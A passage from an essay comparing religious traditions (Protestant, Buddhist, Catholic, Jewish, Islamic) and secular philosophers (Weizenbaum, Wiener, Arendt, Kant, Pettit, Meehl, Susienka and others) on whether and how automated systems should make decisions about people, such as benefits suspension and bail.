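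Some Protestants object to numbering people at all, regardless of how accurate the system is or who is responsible for it. In the Book of Revelation (13:16–18), a beast forces everyone to take a mark, its name or number, on the right hand or forehead, and no one can buy or sell without it. Robert Callahan, a Californian, believed Social Security numbers were this mark and refused to get one for his baby daughter, although the state required it for the family to receive benefits. In 1981 a federal appeals court accepted that his belief was religious. Beverly Butcher, a West Virginia coal miner, objected to a hand scanner that recorded attendance. His employer offered to let him use his left hand because the text mentions the right, but in 2017 another appeals court held that the company was not entitled to correct his theology.

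They reason that a ruler who requires a mark for ordinary life demands a loyalty that belongs to God. Neither a more accurate system nor a right of appeal would resolve this objection. Callahan would still have objected if his daughter had been given the correct number and all the money she was entitled to.

Most biblical scholars read the passage differently. They take the beast to be the Roman Empire, and many take its number, 666, to stand for the letters of the emperor Nero's name. On this reading the mark signifies worship of the emperor and has little to do with identification. In the next chapter the faithful also have a name on their foreheads, and in the Book of Numbers God orders Moses to count the Israelites. But a plague follows King David's census, so counting isn't always harmless in Scripture. Callahan's reading is weak as an interpretation, but he noticed that a number someone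 needs in order to eat is hard to refuse, which arguments about accuracy leave out. The French outcry of 1974 over a single identification number was a secular version of this worry.

### Buddhists on intention and attention

In an early Buddhist discourse, the Buddha identifies karma with intention. People form an intention and then act in body, speech or mind, and these acts are their own in the sense that they shape what those people become and later experience. A machine has no intentions and no future life for its acts to shape. Its acts can therefore belong, in this sense, only to people, and to each person according to what they intended by their part in them.

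Under the early Buddhist monastic code, a monk who tells another to kill a particular man is expelled along with the killer if the killing takes place. If the killer mistakes somebody else for that man, only the killer is expelled, because the first monk didn't intend the victim's death. When an automated weapon strikes the wrong person, this rule oddly leaves nobody to blame, because no second person carried out the order and the person who gave it didn't intend that death. A commander who knows that a tenth of the names on his list are wrong is harder to excuse, but a Buddhist who wants to blame him has to explain why knowing that some deaths will be mistakes is as bad as intending those deaths.

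In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an old Buddhist text, the monk Nagasena tells the king that someone who does wrong unknowingly is worse off than someone who does it knowingly. In his comparison, a man who picks up a red-hot iron ball is burned more badly if he doesn't know it is hot. Buddhists count delusion among the roots of harmful action, so they can treat a reviewer's habit of not examining automated decisions as a fault in itself. This fits poorly with the monastic code, which usually spares people who didn't know. But the code is for deciding whom a community should punish, while Nagasena is describing what ignorance does to a person.

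Peter Hershock, an American philosopher of Buddhism, is more concerned with what happens to people's attention. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), he distinguishes a tool, which anyone can put down, from a technology, which changes the conditions under which everyone lives. A person who refuses to own a smartphone still lives in a society that expects her to have one. Systems that learn what people want and supply it also train them to want more of it. People who leave more choices to such systems get less practice in choosing, and since karma depends on what people repeatedly attend to and intend, they gradually lose some of their ability to change course. Hershock concludes that a system could harm people even if it always gave them what they asked for.

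His argument extends Bainbridge's point about operators' skills to the ability to decide what matters. It would apply to a reviewer who looks at the score first on every file, even if the score is always right.

A more traditional Buddhist could object that people can train their attention in any surroundings, as monks have done in noisy cities and in prisons. On this view, someone who blames her screen for her wandering mind is finding another way to avoid examining her mind. Hershock would answer by appealing to interdependence, the Buddhist teaching that nothing, including a mind, develops by itself. A reviewer might learn to give each file her full attention for two minutes, but her screen would still not show her what happened in February.

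## Secular critiques and the case for automation

Secular critics of automated decisions must explain why it matters who decides without appealing to a soul, a commandment or karma. Some think that only someone who has lived a human life can make certain decisions well. Others object to power that nobody has to justify and nobody can check. Defenders of automation reply that human officials are often inaccurate and inconsistent, which harms the people they judge.

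### Weizenbaum on judgment

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. It disturbed him that people believed it understood them. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued roughly as follows:

1. Judges and psychiatrists need wisdom about human affairs, which people acquire by living among other people.
2. A computer acquires its knowledge differently, so its intelligence is alien to these matters.
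3. Even if it reaches a correct decision, it does so on "bases no human being should be willing to accept".
4. So we ought not to give computers such decisions, even if they can make them.

The second premise concerns the kind of intelligence rather than the amount. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, written after a hostile review by one of the founders of AI, Weizenbaum (1976) said he saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer could become. He also opposed machine psychotherapy even if it "cured" people, because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects, an objection that greater accuracy would not answer.

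Weizenbaum stated his conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes the weaker one, that since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This objection would no longer apply if somebody found out how. But Weizenbaum also wrote that computers "always and necessarily" make decisions on unacceptable bases, which would rule out such tasks permanently.

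In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) argued against the permanent version. He replied that a visiting doctor may treat a community's members better than anyone who belongs to it, so an informed outsider can be competent. He also found the word "bases" unclear. It could mean a computer's internal workings, but we trust people every day without knowing theirs. It could also mean the justifications a computer can offer, which we can examine. MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics, could explain its advice, and in a preliminary test experts accepted its recommended treatments in 75 percent of cases.

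Moor's reply is convincing for antibiotics but less so for psychotherapy, where the listener's own experience of fear or bereavement may be part of the treatment. The cleaner's case involves both kinds of decision. Whether she declared her earnings has a definite answer that nobody needs wisdom to find, but deciding whether to leave her without rent money in the meantime is closer to what Weizenbaum had in mind.

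Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on MYCIN, questioned another of the book's premises, that it is wrong to treat anyone as less than a whole person. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) pointed out that a voter is better off if the people counting ballots treat her as anonymous. He took a more modest standard from the book, that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them.

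### Wiener on literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried more about machines' instructions than about their wisdom. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) retells "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes on a charm for £200 and receives it as consolation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener also imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

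Norbert Wiener argues that a machine pursues the goal people gave it, which may leave out things they care about, and that if it works faster than they can follow, they may discover the omission too late to correct it. He concludes that people who use a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he adds that a machine's users must "ask the right questions in advance" without fully understanding how it will answer them.

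People also pursue badly chosen goals. A 1 percent target gave NaviHealth's human case managers a reason to end patients' care early, but some of them noticed what the target left out and asked for longer stays anyway. A program that counts only days would not have done so, and it could have processed thousands of patients before anyone checked its decisions. Wiener's warning is therefore strongest for decisions that a system makes quickly and nobody can undo. It isn't an argument against automation in general, which is why Buchanan, who wanted to divide work sensibly between people and computers, preferred Wiener.

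Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, added that technical habits of thought can keep people from asking whether they need a system at all. They ask instead which electronics will make a large data bank safe. This criticism is close to Ellul's complaint about technique. It applies to an agency that spends a year improving its fraud score without discussing whether suspicion justifies stopping payments.

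### Arendt on rule by nobody

Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, wrote about officials rather than computers. In *On Violence* (1970), she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and considered it the most tyrannical form of government. Her reasoning was roughly this:

1. People can call power to account only if they can find someone to answer for its use.
2. In a bureaucracy, power runs through so many offices that nobody answers for the result.
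3. So people can't call a bureaucracy to account, however badly it treats them.

The second premise is too strong, although software seems to support it by making it possible to remove even the clerk at the counter. Robodebt looked like rule by nobody to the people it billed, but Holmes identified who had misled whom. Arendt herself gave the best reply in a 1964 essay on personal responsibility under dictatorship. She wrote that when a defendant pleads that he was only a cog, a court can ask him why he became a cog and why he remained one.

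Arendt's "Nobody" therefore describes what people meet when they complain better than it describes who is responsible. No claimant could have produced a public account of what the Robodebt officials had done. That took an inquiry with legal powers, which reported eight years after the scheme began. An agency could answer part of Arendt's complaint by including in every suspension letter the name of the official who set the threshold.

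### The Kantian demand for reasons

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant considers a man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it. The lender can't agree to what the borrower is doing, because the plan works only if he doesn't know about it. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon later proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Applied to scores, the Kantian argument is as follows:

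1. An organisation may impose a serious burden on a person only for reasons she could accept.
2. She can't accept or dispute reasons that nobody can give her.
3. An organisation that acts on a score it can't explain has no such reasons to give.
4. So it wrongs her by acting on the score, even if the score is right.

The second premise may rest on a confusion between what a person could accept and what she understands. Patients willingly take drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Suppose a secret program would wrongly suspend 400 honest claimants a year, and a program that anyone can read would wrongly suspend 600. A claimant who doesn't know whether either program would wrongly suspend her could reasonably choose the secret one.

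A Kantian can answer that patients may refuse the drug, and that people can correct mistakes more easily if they know the reasons. If 300 of the 600 people wronged by the readable program win their appeals because they can see what went wrong, but only 50 of the 400 wronged by the secret program do, 300 people remain wronged under the readable program and 350 under the secret one. The objection therefore succeeds only if the secret program still does better after appeals, which test results alone can't show.

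Language models can write fluent reasons for a decision that nobody considered. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a benefits program in Nevada, where experts warned that hurried staff might miss facts the software had invented, and that a court hearing a later appeal could not simply substitute its own judgment. A letter written by such a model would give the cleaner reasons, but they would not be the agency's reasons for suspending her unless an official had checked and accepted them.

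### Unchecked power and legitimacy

Pettit, who later wrote on group responsibility with List, revived an older idea of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997). A slave whose master is kind is still unfree, because the master could interfere with him at any time. Pettit calls this domination. The argument against automated sorting follows from it:

1. Whoever can interfere in a person's choices without any effective check dominates her, even if he never does it.
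2. An agency that can lower its threshold from 80 to 60 overnight, with nobody able to stop it on claimants' behalf, has such power over them.
3. So it dominates them even in years when it treats them all well.

This explains why a claimant might resent a system that has always scored her correctly. However, officials who decide by hand may have more unchecked power than software does. A caseworker who dislikes the claimant can lose her form on purpose, whereas a program that applies a published rule treats her like everyone else. Someone who shares Pettit's view should therefore welcome automation when Parliament has set the rule and a court can review its use, but should object to secret weights and to a threshold that the director can change alone.

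Danaher's "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016) is about the public as a whole. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He adapts David Estlund's argument against rule by experts:

1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in it and understand it.
2. Opaque algorithms leave people less opportunity to do either.
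3. So growing reliance on them threatens the legitimacy of government.

Everyone has this complaint, including people with excellent scores. But most citizens regard taxes as legitimate even though few understand the tax code. A procedure may be legitimate if courts, elected representatives and independent experts can examine it on everyone's behalf, and good results may add to its legitimacy. Danaher considers accepting some loss of participation in return for better decisions, but he doubts that a comfortable compromise can be found. Requiring only that others can examine a procedure on the public's behalf seems more reasonable than his first premise. The vendor's fraud score would fail this lower standard too, because no court or member of parliament has seen the weights.

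### Machines for the poor

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil observed in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that privileged people deal mostly with other people, while the masses deal mostly with machines. An exclusive law firm interviews applicants in person, while a fast-food chain screens its applicants with software. Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* adds that governments hold more data on the poor than on wealthier people. The child-welfare program in Allegheny County draws on records of public services, so it has less information about a family that pays privately for drug treatment.

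According to the distributive argument, it is valuable to be heard by someone who can depart from the rules, but organisations offer this mainly to customers they want to keep. On this view, automation gives poor people less of a hearing and a larger share of the errors. Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* likewise points out that not everyone can bear technology's "distributive failures". For example, a cleaner whose bank card is wrongly blocked may lose her flat over one missed payment, while a surgeon would only be inconvenienced.

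This argument shows that the treatment is unequal, but not that being judged by a machine is worse. Eubanks traces today's systems back to the poorhouse, which people ran without software, often cruelly. If a program judges applicants more accurately than an interviewer, the rich applicant who gets an interview may be assessed less reliably. Giving everyone better software could also end the inequality. So the distributive argument depends partly on how accurately people judge.

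### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple formulas at predicting such things as who would complete a training course and which prisoners would reoffend. The formulas matched or beat the experts in all but one. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies and found formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in no more than 16 percent of the studies, though in many others the two did about equally well.

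Meehl also gave the best-known reason for overriding a formula. A formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The cleaner's payroll fault was likewise a rare, decisive fact that the score left out. But people think they see such facts far more often than they occur, so their overrides tend to make predictions worse.

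In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein added an argument from consistency. They define noise as unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. In one study they describe, 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 invented offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random differed by more than three and a half years on average for the same offender.

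*Noise* measures total error by averaging the squares of the individual errors, which gives

error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the spread of judgments around their own average. Suppose a claimant should receive 500 a month, and four officials would award her 440, 480, 520 and 560. Their average is exactly right, so their bias is zero, but their total error is 2,000. A program that always awards 470 has a bias of −30, no noise, and a total error of only 900.

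However, the formula counts overpayment and underpayment as equally bad, while the claimant may mind underpayment more. Three of the four officials would have paid her more than the program does, and if she had drawn the stingiest one, a colleague might have corrected him on appeal. The program would award her 470 every time. When one program replaces many officials, its mistakes also fall on the same kind of person everywhere, as Mobley alleges happened to him. Consistency is therefore an improvement only if someone keeps looking for the errors the program repeats.

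### A simulation of bail decisions

The most detailed argument for automation in the courts is "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They used records of about 758,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had decided whether to release each person before trial, and state law allowed them to consider only the risk that the person would not return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict that risk from age, current charge and criminal record, then tested it on other cases.

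The researchers couldn't simply compare the program's choices with the judges', because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Instead, they relied on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 85 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 75. The program "jails" the ten it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 85, whose behaviour after release is on record. If fewer of the remaining 75 missed court than of the strict judge's 75, the program chose better than the strict judge did.

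In a broader simulation, the researchers estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The program could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without more missed dates. The judges had jailed about 264 of every 1,000 defendants, so the second option would have kept up to about 111 of those 264 out of jail. The program could have achieved these gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, and most of those released then missed court.

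These figures are based on the assumption that judges would obey the program, and partly on estimates about people who were never released. Judges may also care about things the program didn't predict, such as whether a defendant has children at home. The researchers found no sign that other kinds of crime would rise, but they couldn't test for every legitimate aim a judge might have.

Field evidence has been less encouraging. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits, while missed court dates and crime before trial went up a little. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues ran an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, and reported in 2025 that showing a judge a risk score did not significantly improve bail decisions. Decisions based on the score alone would generally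 have been worse than the judge's.

Both places used simple points scores rather than Kleinberg's program, so their results don't refute the simulation. But they show that a government can't get the simulated benefits just by adopting a score. Much of the gain depends on people following the program when it is right, an assumption built into the simulation.

### Whether people owe one another a human decision

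Even a program that delivered every simulated gain would not satisfy Christine Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues for a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases:

1. Every person is entitled to "recognition respect", a term from Darwall for the respect owed to someone simply as a person.
2. When a judge or doctor makes a life-altering decision, this respect requires someone to endorse the decision for this particular person, aware of what it will mean for her. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
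3. An AI system can't do this, and neither does a person who merely reports its output.
4. So at least some people facing such decisions have a right to a human decision, even if an AI system would reach the same one.

The argument differs from those about responsibility gaps because it applies even when nothing has gone wrong. Susienka adds that people who hand over such decisions also lose something, because having to impose a harsh sentence in person gives a judge occasion to ask whether the law is right. If nobody has to do this, a society may stop questioning its laws.

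She doesn't think a reviewer with an override button solves the problem, because such reviewers seldom use it. But she accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone who has experienced biased courts might prefer an AI judge. She wants public debate to settle where the right applies.

A critic can object that many human decisions involve no such recognition. A judge who sets bail in three minutes without looking up bears little of the burden of deciding, and the two-minute reviewer bears less. Susienka is describing a right to a certain kind of attention, which employing a human being doesn't guarantee. If the New York simulation is roughly right, requiring a judge to decide would also keep some defendants in jail who could otherwise be released, and most of them would probably give up the recognition to get out.

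Her argument is stronger where a decision is hard to separate from how someone delivers it. A patient who learns that treatment has stopped working needs a doctor who has thought about her case, even if a program made the prognosis. The doctor can rely on the program's prognosis and still decide with the patient how to respond to it.

Governments have endorsed something weaker. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those whose guidelines support having a human review important automated decisions and make the final call. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines the version in Article 22 of the GDPR and concludes that it "has failed on all counts", including accuracy and dignity. He proposes that the law foster human agency in other ways instead of focusing on humans in the loop.

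The American legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that a right to a human decision is desirable. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he argues that it could block improvements, and that there is no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to remedy. This exception matters because an official who misreads a payslip can correct the mistake the same afternoon, while an agency that doesn't understand how its system produced a score may not know what to correct.

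### Answering for a refusal

An organisation that rejects a more accurate system accepts the extra errors. If officials wrongly suspend 600 claimants a year and a well-tested program would wrongly suspend 400, an agency that keeps the officials suspends 200 more people than it had to. The agency is still responsible even though nobody can identify those 200 people and they won't know to complain. The same is true of an agency that sets a careless threshold. Meehl wrote in 1986 that it is a "shabby excuse" to prefer a less accurate method because it feels warmer to the person making the prediction.

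The agency may still have good reasons to refuse. Perhaps only 100 people would be wrongly suspended either way. The program would then spare 500 people but wrongly suspend 300 whom the officials would have paid, and those 300 could ask why the agency had exchanged their safety for other people's. The program's errors might also be harder to reverse, or the vendor might keep the right to change the weights. The agency could explain any of these reasons to the 200, but saying that a person should decide is not enough by itself, particularly if that person has only two minutes.

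Moor thought that people who let computers decide have a continuing duty to ask how competent the computer is, how that has been shown, and why using it is better than using a person. The same questions apply to officials, whose error rates agencies seldom measure. He thought there would be a good case for removing the human override if computers drove so much better than people that overriding them caused more deaths. The only thing he would never let computers decide is what our basic goals and values should be. In his view, a program might decide whether the cleaner's wages match her declaration, but not whether catching one more fraud is worth 13 false accusations.

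## Where religious and secular critiques differ

Moor, a secular philosopher, and Pope Leo XIV would each keep some decisions away from computers, and both expect a person to answer for what a system does. Critics of automation agree on much of this, but their different reasons lead them to different conclusions in harder cases. People of the same faith or philosophy also often disagree.

### The Rome Call

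On 28 February 2020, the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life signed its *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The signatories accept that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does, and propose a duty to explain a system's purpose as well as its criteria. According to the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and other religious leaders signed the Call in Hiroshima in July 2024, at an event that brought together eleven religions.

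The Rome Call borrows its language on human dignity from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which states that all people are born free and equal in dignity but doesn't say why. Few Buddhists could have signed a text that based dignity on the image of a creator. The signatories had their own reasons for signing, and IBM's John Kelly gave a partly commercial one when he said that society would trust AI more if companies dealt directly with questions of responsibility, according to the original press release reproduced in Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022). The Vatican claims that the Rome Call represents most people on the planet because 85 percent of people identify with a religion, but a religious leader's signature is poor evidence of what believers think about fraud scores.

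The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain thought such agreement was possible and valuable. Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal* repeats his story about ideological opponents who agreed on a list of rights "provided we are not asked why". Maritain was describing a discussion at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, so the story is weak evidence of how the Declaration's drafters agreed. According to the UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), UNESCO had surveyed thinkers around the world on the philosophical basis of rights and received about sixty replies. Most members of the commission drafting the Declaration apparently hadn't known about the survey, and the commission voted 8 to 4 to leave UNESCO's report out of its work.

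Maritain believed that people with different philosophies could reach the same practical conclusions. In *Nature and Rights*, Elinor Gardner replies that a list of rights contains abstract principles, and that people need a shared view of human nature to decide between them when they conflict. For example, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights supports education that promotes tolerance, but it also gives parents a prior right to choose their children's education, and some parents will choose an intolerant one.

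The principles of the Rome Call can conflict in the same way. A secret program that makes fewer mistakes than a readable one is more reliable but less transparent, and the text doesn't rank the two principles. Elinor Gardner is right that the principles alone don't settle this, but a shared view of human nature might not either, since two Catholics could easily disagree about which program to use.

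### The premises compared

The main answers to five questions are as follows. Consequentialists, in the right-hand column, judge acts and rules by their results.

| Question | Religious answers | Secular answers |
|---|---|---|
| Why do people matter? | God made them in his image (Jews and Christians), God entrusted them with duties (Muslims), or they can awaken (Buddhists) | They can reason (Kantians), or they can suffer and flourish (many consequentialists) |
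| Why shouldn't a machine judge them? | It has no conscience, or no duty to God | It hasn't lived a human life (Weizenbaum) or can't bear the moral weight (Susienka). Meehl would let it judge if it judged better |
| To whom do people answer? | God and the person they wronged | The person they wronged and the public |
| Is mercy owed? | Often, by people who need mercy themselves | Usually not, and it may be unfair to others |
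| Can guilt remain when nobody is to blame? | Jewish and Islamic law require atonement for some unintended harms, while Catholics excuse unavoidable ignorance | Williams thinks a special kind of regret remains. Others tie guilt to control |

Whom people answer to matters most when nobody finds out what they did. If the vendor's product manager destroys the test on late wages, she may never have to face the cleaner or the public. But if she is a believer, she thinks she still has to face God, which gives her a reason to be honest when nobody is watching. Her belief doesn't help the cleaner, who gets nothing until other people find out about the test. Answering to God doesn't let a wrongdoer avoid the victim either. The Mishnah, an early code of rabbinic law, teaches that the Day of Atonement doesn't atone for a wrong against another person until the wrongdoer has appeased that person.

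Religious duties of mercy can be specific. The Quran (2:280) requires creditors to give a debtor in hardship more time, and recommends cancelling the debt as a better but voluntary act. Kant was suspicious of pardons. He thought a ruler could forgive wrongs done to himself, but wronged his subjects by forgiving their crimes against one another. On a similar view, an official who excuses a fraud is being generous with other people's money. This objection has less force against giving parents time to repay money they owe because of an honest mistake.

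Religious traditions also give people ways to atone for harm they caused innocently. Under the Quran (4:92), someone who kills a believer by accident owes the family compensation and must also do penance, such as fasting for two months. Williams's lorry driver may feel a similar need to atone, but a secular society offers him little beyond insurance and an inquiry. An engineer whose carefully tested program missed a tumour is in a similar position.

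### Four test cases

If the benefits agency made its score accurate and fair, had an investigator check each file before anyone stopped a payment, let claimants contest the result, and named the responsible official in the letter, Leo could accept the system, and so could most Kantians and consequentialists. Pettit would still want someone to be able to stop the official from changing the threshold unilaterally. Robert Callahan, who refused a Social Security number for his daughter, would reject the system entirely. He and the others disagree about whether numbering people is wrong in itself or only when done badly. Protestants also disagree about this, since Southern Baptists, in their statement on AI, ask for accountable use and not for an end to numbering.

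A prisoner may have reformed and still have a correctly high risk score. Of every 100 prisoners with his record, 60 commit another crime within three years of release, and he is one of the 40 who would not. If he can show that he has changed, almost everyone agrees that the parole board should consider the evidence, as Meehl would consider the professor's broken leg. The case is harder if he has changed but has no evidence of it.

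A consequentialist would weigh the crimes the 60 would commit against the freedom of the 40 who would not reoffend, and might keep all of them in prison. A Kantian would object to holding a man beyond his sentence because of what other people did, but would have a weaker objection to refusing him early release from a sentence he deserves. Pope Francis's hope that people can change applies in both situations. The disagreement depends on whether a prisoner is owed any mercy before he has earned it. A Christian who puts a ruler's duty to protect the innocent first might still agree with the consequentialist, because releasing everyone with this score would also release the 60.

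The third case is a warehouse picker who agrees to follow a handset and does better under it. Her pay rises, her back stops hurting, and she likes not having to plan her route. These benefits may settle the matter for a consequentialist. Raz and Oshana would first ask about her other options and her employer's power over her, and Hershock would worry about the handset's effect on her attention. The verdict depends on whether something can be bad for a person who wants it and benefits from it in every way she cares about.

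Religious critics can't simply object that obedience is degrading, because monks and nuns vow obedience. The sixth-century *Rule of Saint Benedict* requires monks to obey the abbot promptly, but it also says that he will answer to God for each of them and must adapt to their different characters. A handset that directs a warehouse picker can't take responsibility for her, so on this model her employer must, and the employer would have to know more about her than her scanning speed.

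The fourth case is a hypothetical judge who wrongly jails 60 of every 1,000 defendants, where a program would wrongly jail 40. Meehl would use the program, but Susienka might still want the judge to decide. They disagree about whether a human judgment is part of what a defendant is owed or only a way of reaching the right result.

Kantians can take either side. One might say that respect requires a person to take responsibility for jailing someone. Another might say that nobody could reasonably accept a 50 percent higher risk of wrongful imprisonment in exchange for that respect. Muslims who judge AI by the public interest could disagree in much the same way, depending on whether they weigh benefits or put duties first.

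A Talmudic story (Bava Metzia 59b) supports the judge. During a dispute over ritual law, a voice from heaven announces that Rabbi Eliezer is right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority overrules the voice. On this view, people can have authority to decide even when a more reliable source disagrees. But the rabbis were interpreting a law, so the story gives less support to a judge who ignores better evidence about whether a defendant will return to court.

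### Dignity without theology

The American legal scholar Michael Perry doubts that secular critics can support the dignity they appeal to. Providence's *From Where Do Human Rights Come?* (2025) sets out his argument that human rights depend on the sacredness of every human being and that, because the idea of the sacred is "ineliminably religious", the idea of human rights is religious too. Perry's *The Gospel According to Dworkin* opens with Arendt's observation that the world saw nothing sacred in the humanity of people who had lost everything else.

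Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher named in Perry's title, rejected the second step. He thought people who don't believe in God can still regard a life as sacred because of what nature and human effort have put into it, as they can a great painting or an animal species. Perry objects that this shows only that human life is sacred *to us*. If that is all it shows, an official who feels no awe at a claimant's life has made no mistake.

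Kantians argue, without appealing to sacredness, that if I expect others to respect my purposes because I am a person who has purposes, I must respect theirs. An article in Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, criticises a related argument by the legal philosopher John Finnis, a Catholic who wanted a basis for rights that didn't depend on faith. It objects that my well-being can matter to me while yours doesn't, without contradiction. The Kantian argument is also hard to extend to infants and people with severe dementia, whom the Vatican's account plainly includes.

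In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt accepts what Leo says about dignity but not its theological foundation. He relies on Cora Diamond, who pointed out that the wrongness of killing doesn't fully explain why people refuse to eat one another, since nobody thinks it would be fine to eat those who are already dead. We also give people names instead of numbers and treat their bodies with solemnity. Harcourt thinks these responses are part of our biology and come before any religious or secular theory about them.

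Harcourt's account suggests a secular reason for letting claimants meet an official. If people recognise one another partly through faces and bodies, officials who see only scores lose some of what normally restrains them. This argument is weaker against someone who doesn't respond to faces and bodies in this way. Harcourt admits that hostile ideologies can damage this recognition, and he needs a reason to call that damage a moral loss as well as a change in behaviour.

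Theology supplies a reason to value people equally, but only to those who accept it. If God values everyone equally, an official who believes in God is mistaken to value the cleaner less. Perry has therefore shown that secular explanations of dignity are incomplete, but not that secular people have no reason to respect it. In 2011, Emory Magazine's *Self-Evident Truths?* reported a milder version of his view, that a purely secular basis is "not as easy" to provide. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why Be Reasonable?* raises a different worry, taken from the poet Czesław Miłosz, that respect for rights may not last long once people stop believing in its religious basis. This is a prediction about societies, which a philosophical argument can't confirm.

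### Responses to the encyclical

Many non-believers welcomed Leo's encyclical in 2026. Hedges (2026), in *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, notes that Chris Olah, an atheist and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took part in the encyclical's launch. Bordoloi, in *Pope Leo's Surprising AI Awareness and What It Says About Our World*, praises the pope's understanding of AI after admitting to skipping the parts about doctrine.

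Humanist Perspectives' *Magnificent Humanity* describes a complete rewriting of the encyclical that replaces each essential theological claim with an appeal to shared reason and keeps the practical conclusions. The article, written with help from an AI model, calls the disagreement about foundations "real and important". The rewriting shows that secular premises are compatible with Leo's conclusions, but not that they lead to those conclusions, because people can attach many different premises to the same conclusion.

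Not everyone accepted the conclusions, either. Leo wants a widely shared ethical code for AI, but Harcourt points out that people can reach a consensus on something bad or trivial, and would rather have many competing voices. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI* complained that the encyclical avoids discussing the risk that AI will destroy humanity. In *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence*, Umphrey (2026) asks whether the Vatican and Anthropic, which present a united front, really agree.

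Some of the encyclical's supporters don't want readers to set the theology aside. At the launch, the theologian Anna Rowlands said that the letter applies the Gospel to AI and is "not a neutral consideration" of what it means to flourish. She added that today's technologies aren't neutral either (Rowlands, 2026, *Address by Anna Rowlands*).

### Religious reasons in public rules

A member of parliament might propose a law forbidding software from stopping anyone's benefits without a person's approval, on the grounds that a program knows nothing of God's mercy. The law would also bind people who don't believe in God. The American philosopher John Rawls held that citizens should justify basic laws to one another with reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies could reasonably accept. In 1997 he added "the proviso", which allows people to bring religious arguments into political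 debate at any time, provided that someone in due course gives adequate public reasons for the same proposal. The member could meet this condition by pointing out that a family may lose its home before an appeal succeeds.

Rawls applied the same rule to secular philosophies. Under it, a humanist who bases the ban on a complete theory of human reason, or a Kantian who bases it on autonomy, must also offer a reason that others can share. This casts doubt on the claim in Humanist Perspectives that humanism can make Leo's argument universal by removing the theology, since a Muslim or a Buddhist may find the humanist's foundations as foreign as the pope's.

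The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought Rawls asked too much of ordinary believers, who may be unable to separate their political reasons from their faith. He would let them argue in religious terms in public and require secular reasons only in parliaments, courts and ministries. He also gave secular citizens a duty to help translate religious arguments into secular terms, since religious language may contain insights they lack. His best-known example is the idea that God made people in his image, which others have translated into the equal dignity of everyone. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, attempted a similar translation for scientists in *Nature*. According to Zeale's *Nature op-ed Pope Leo's encyclical deserves serious attention from the scientific community*, Benanti presented the encyclical as a diagnosis of who governs AI and on whose behalf.

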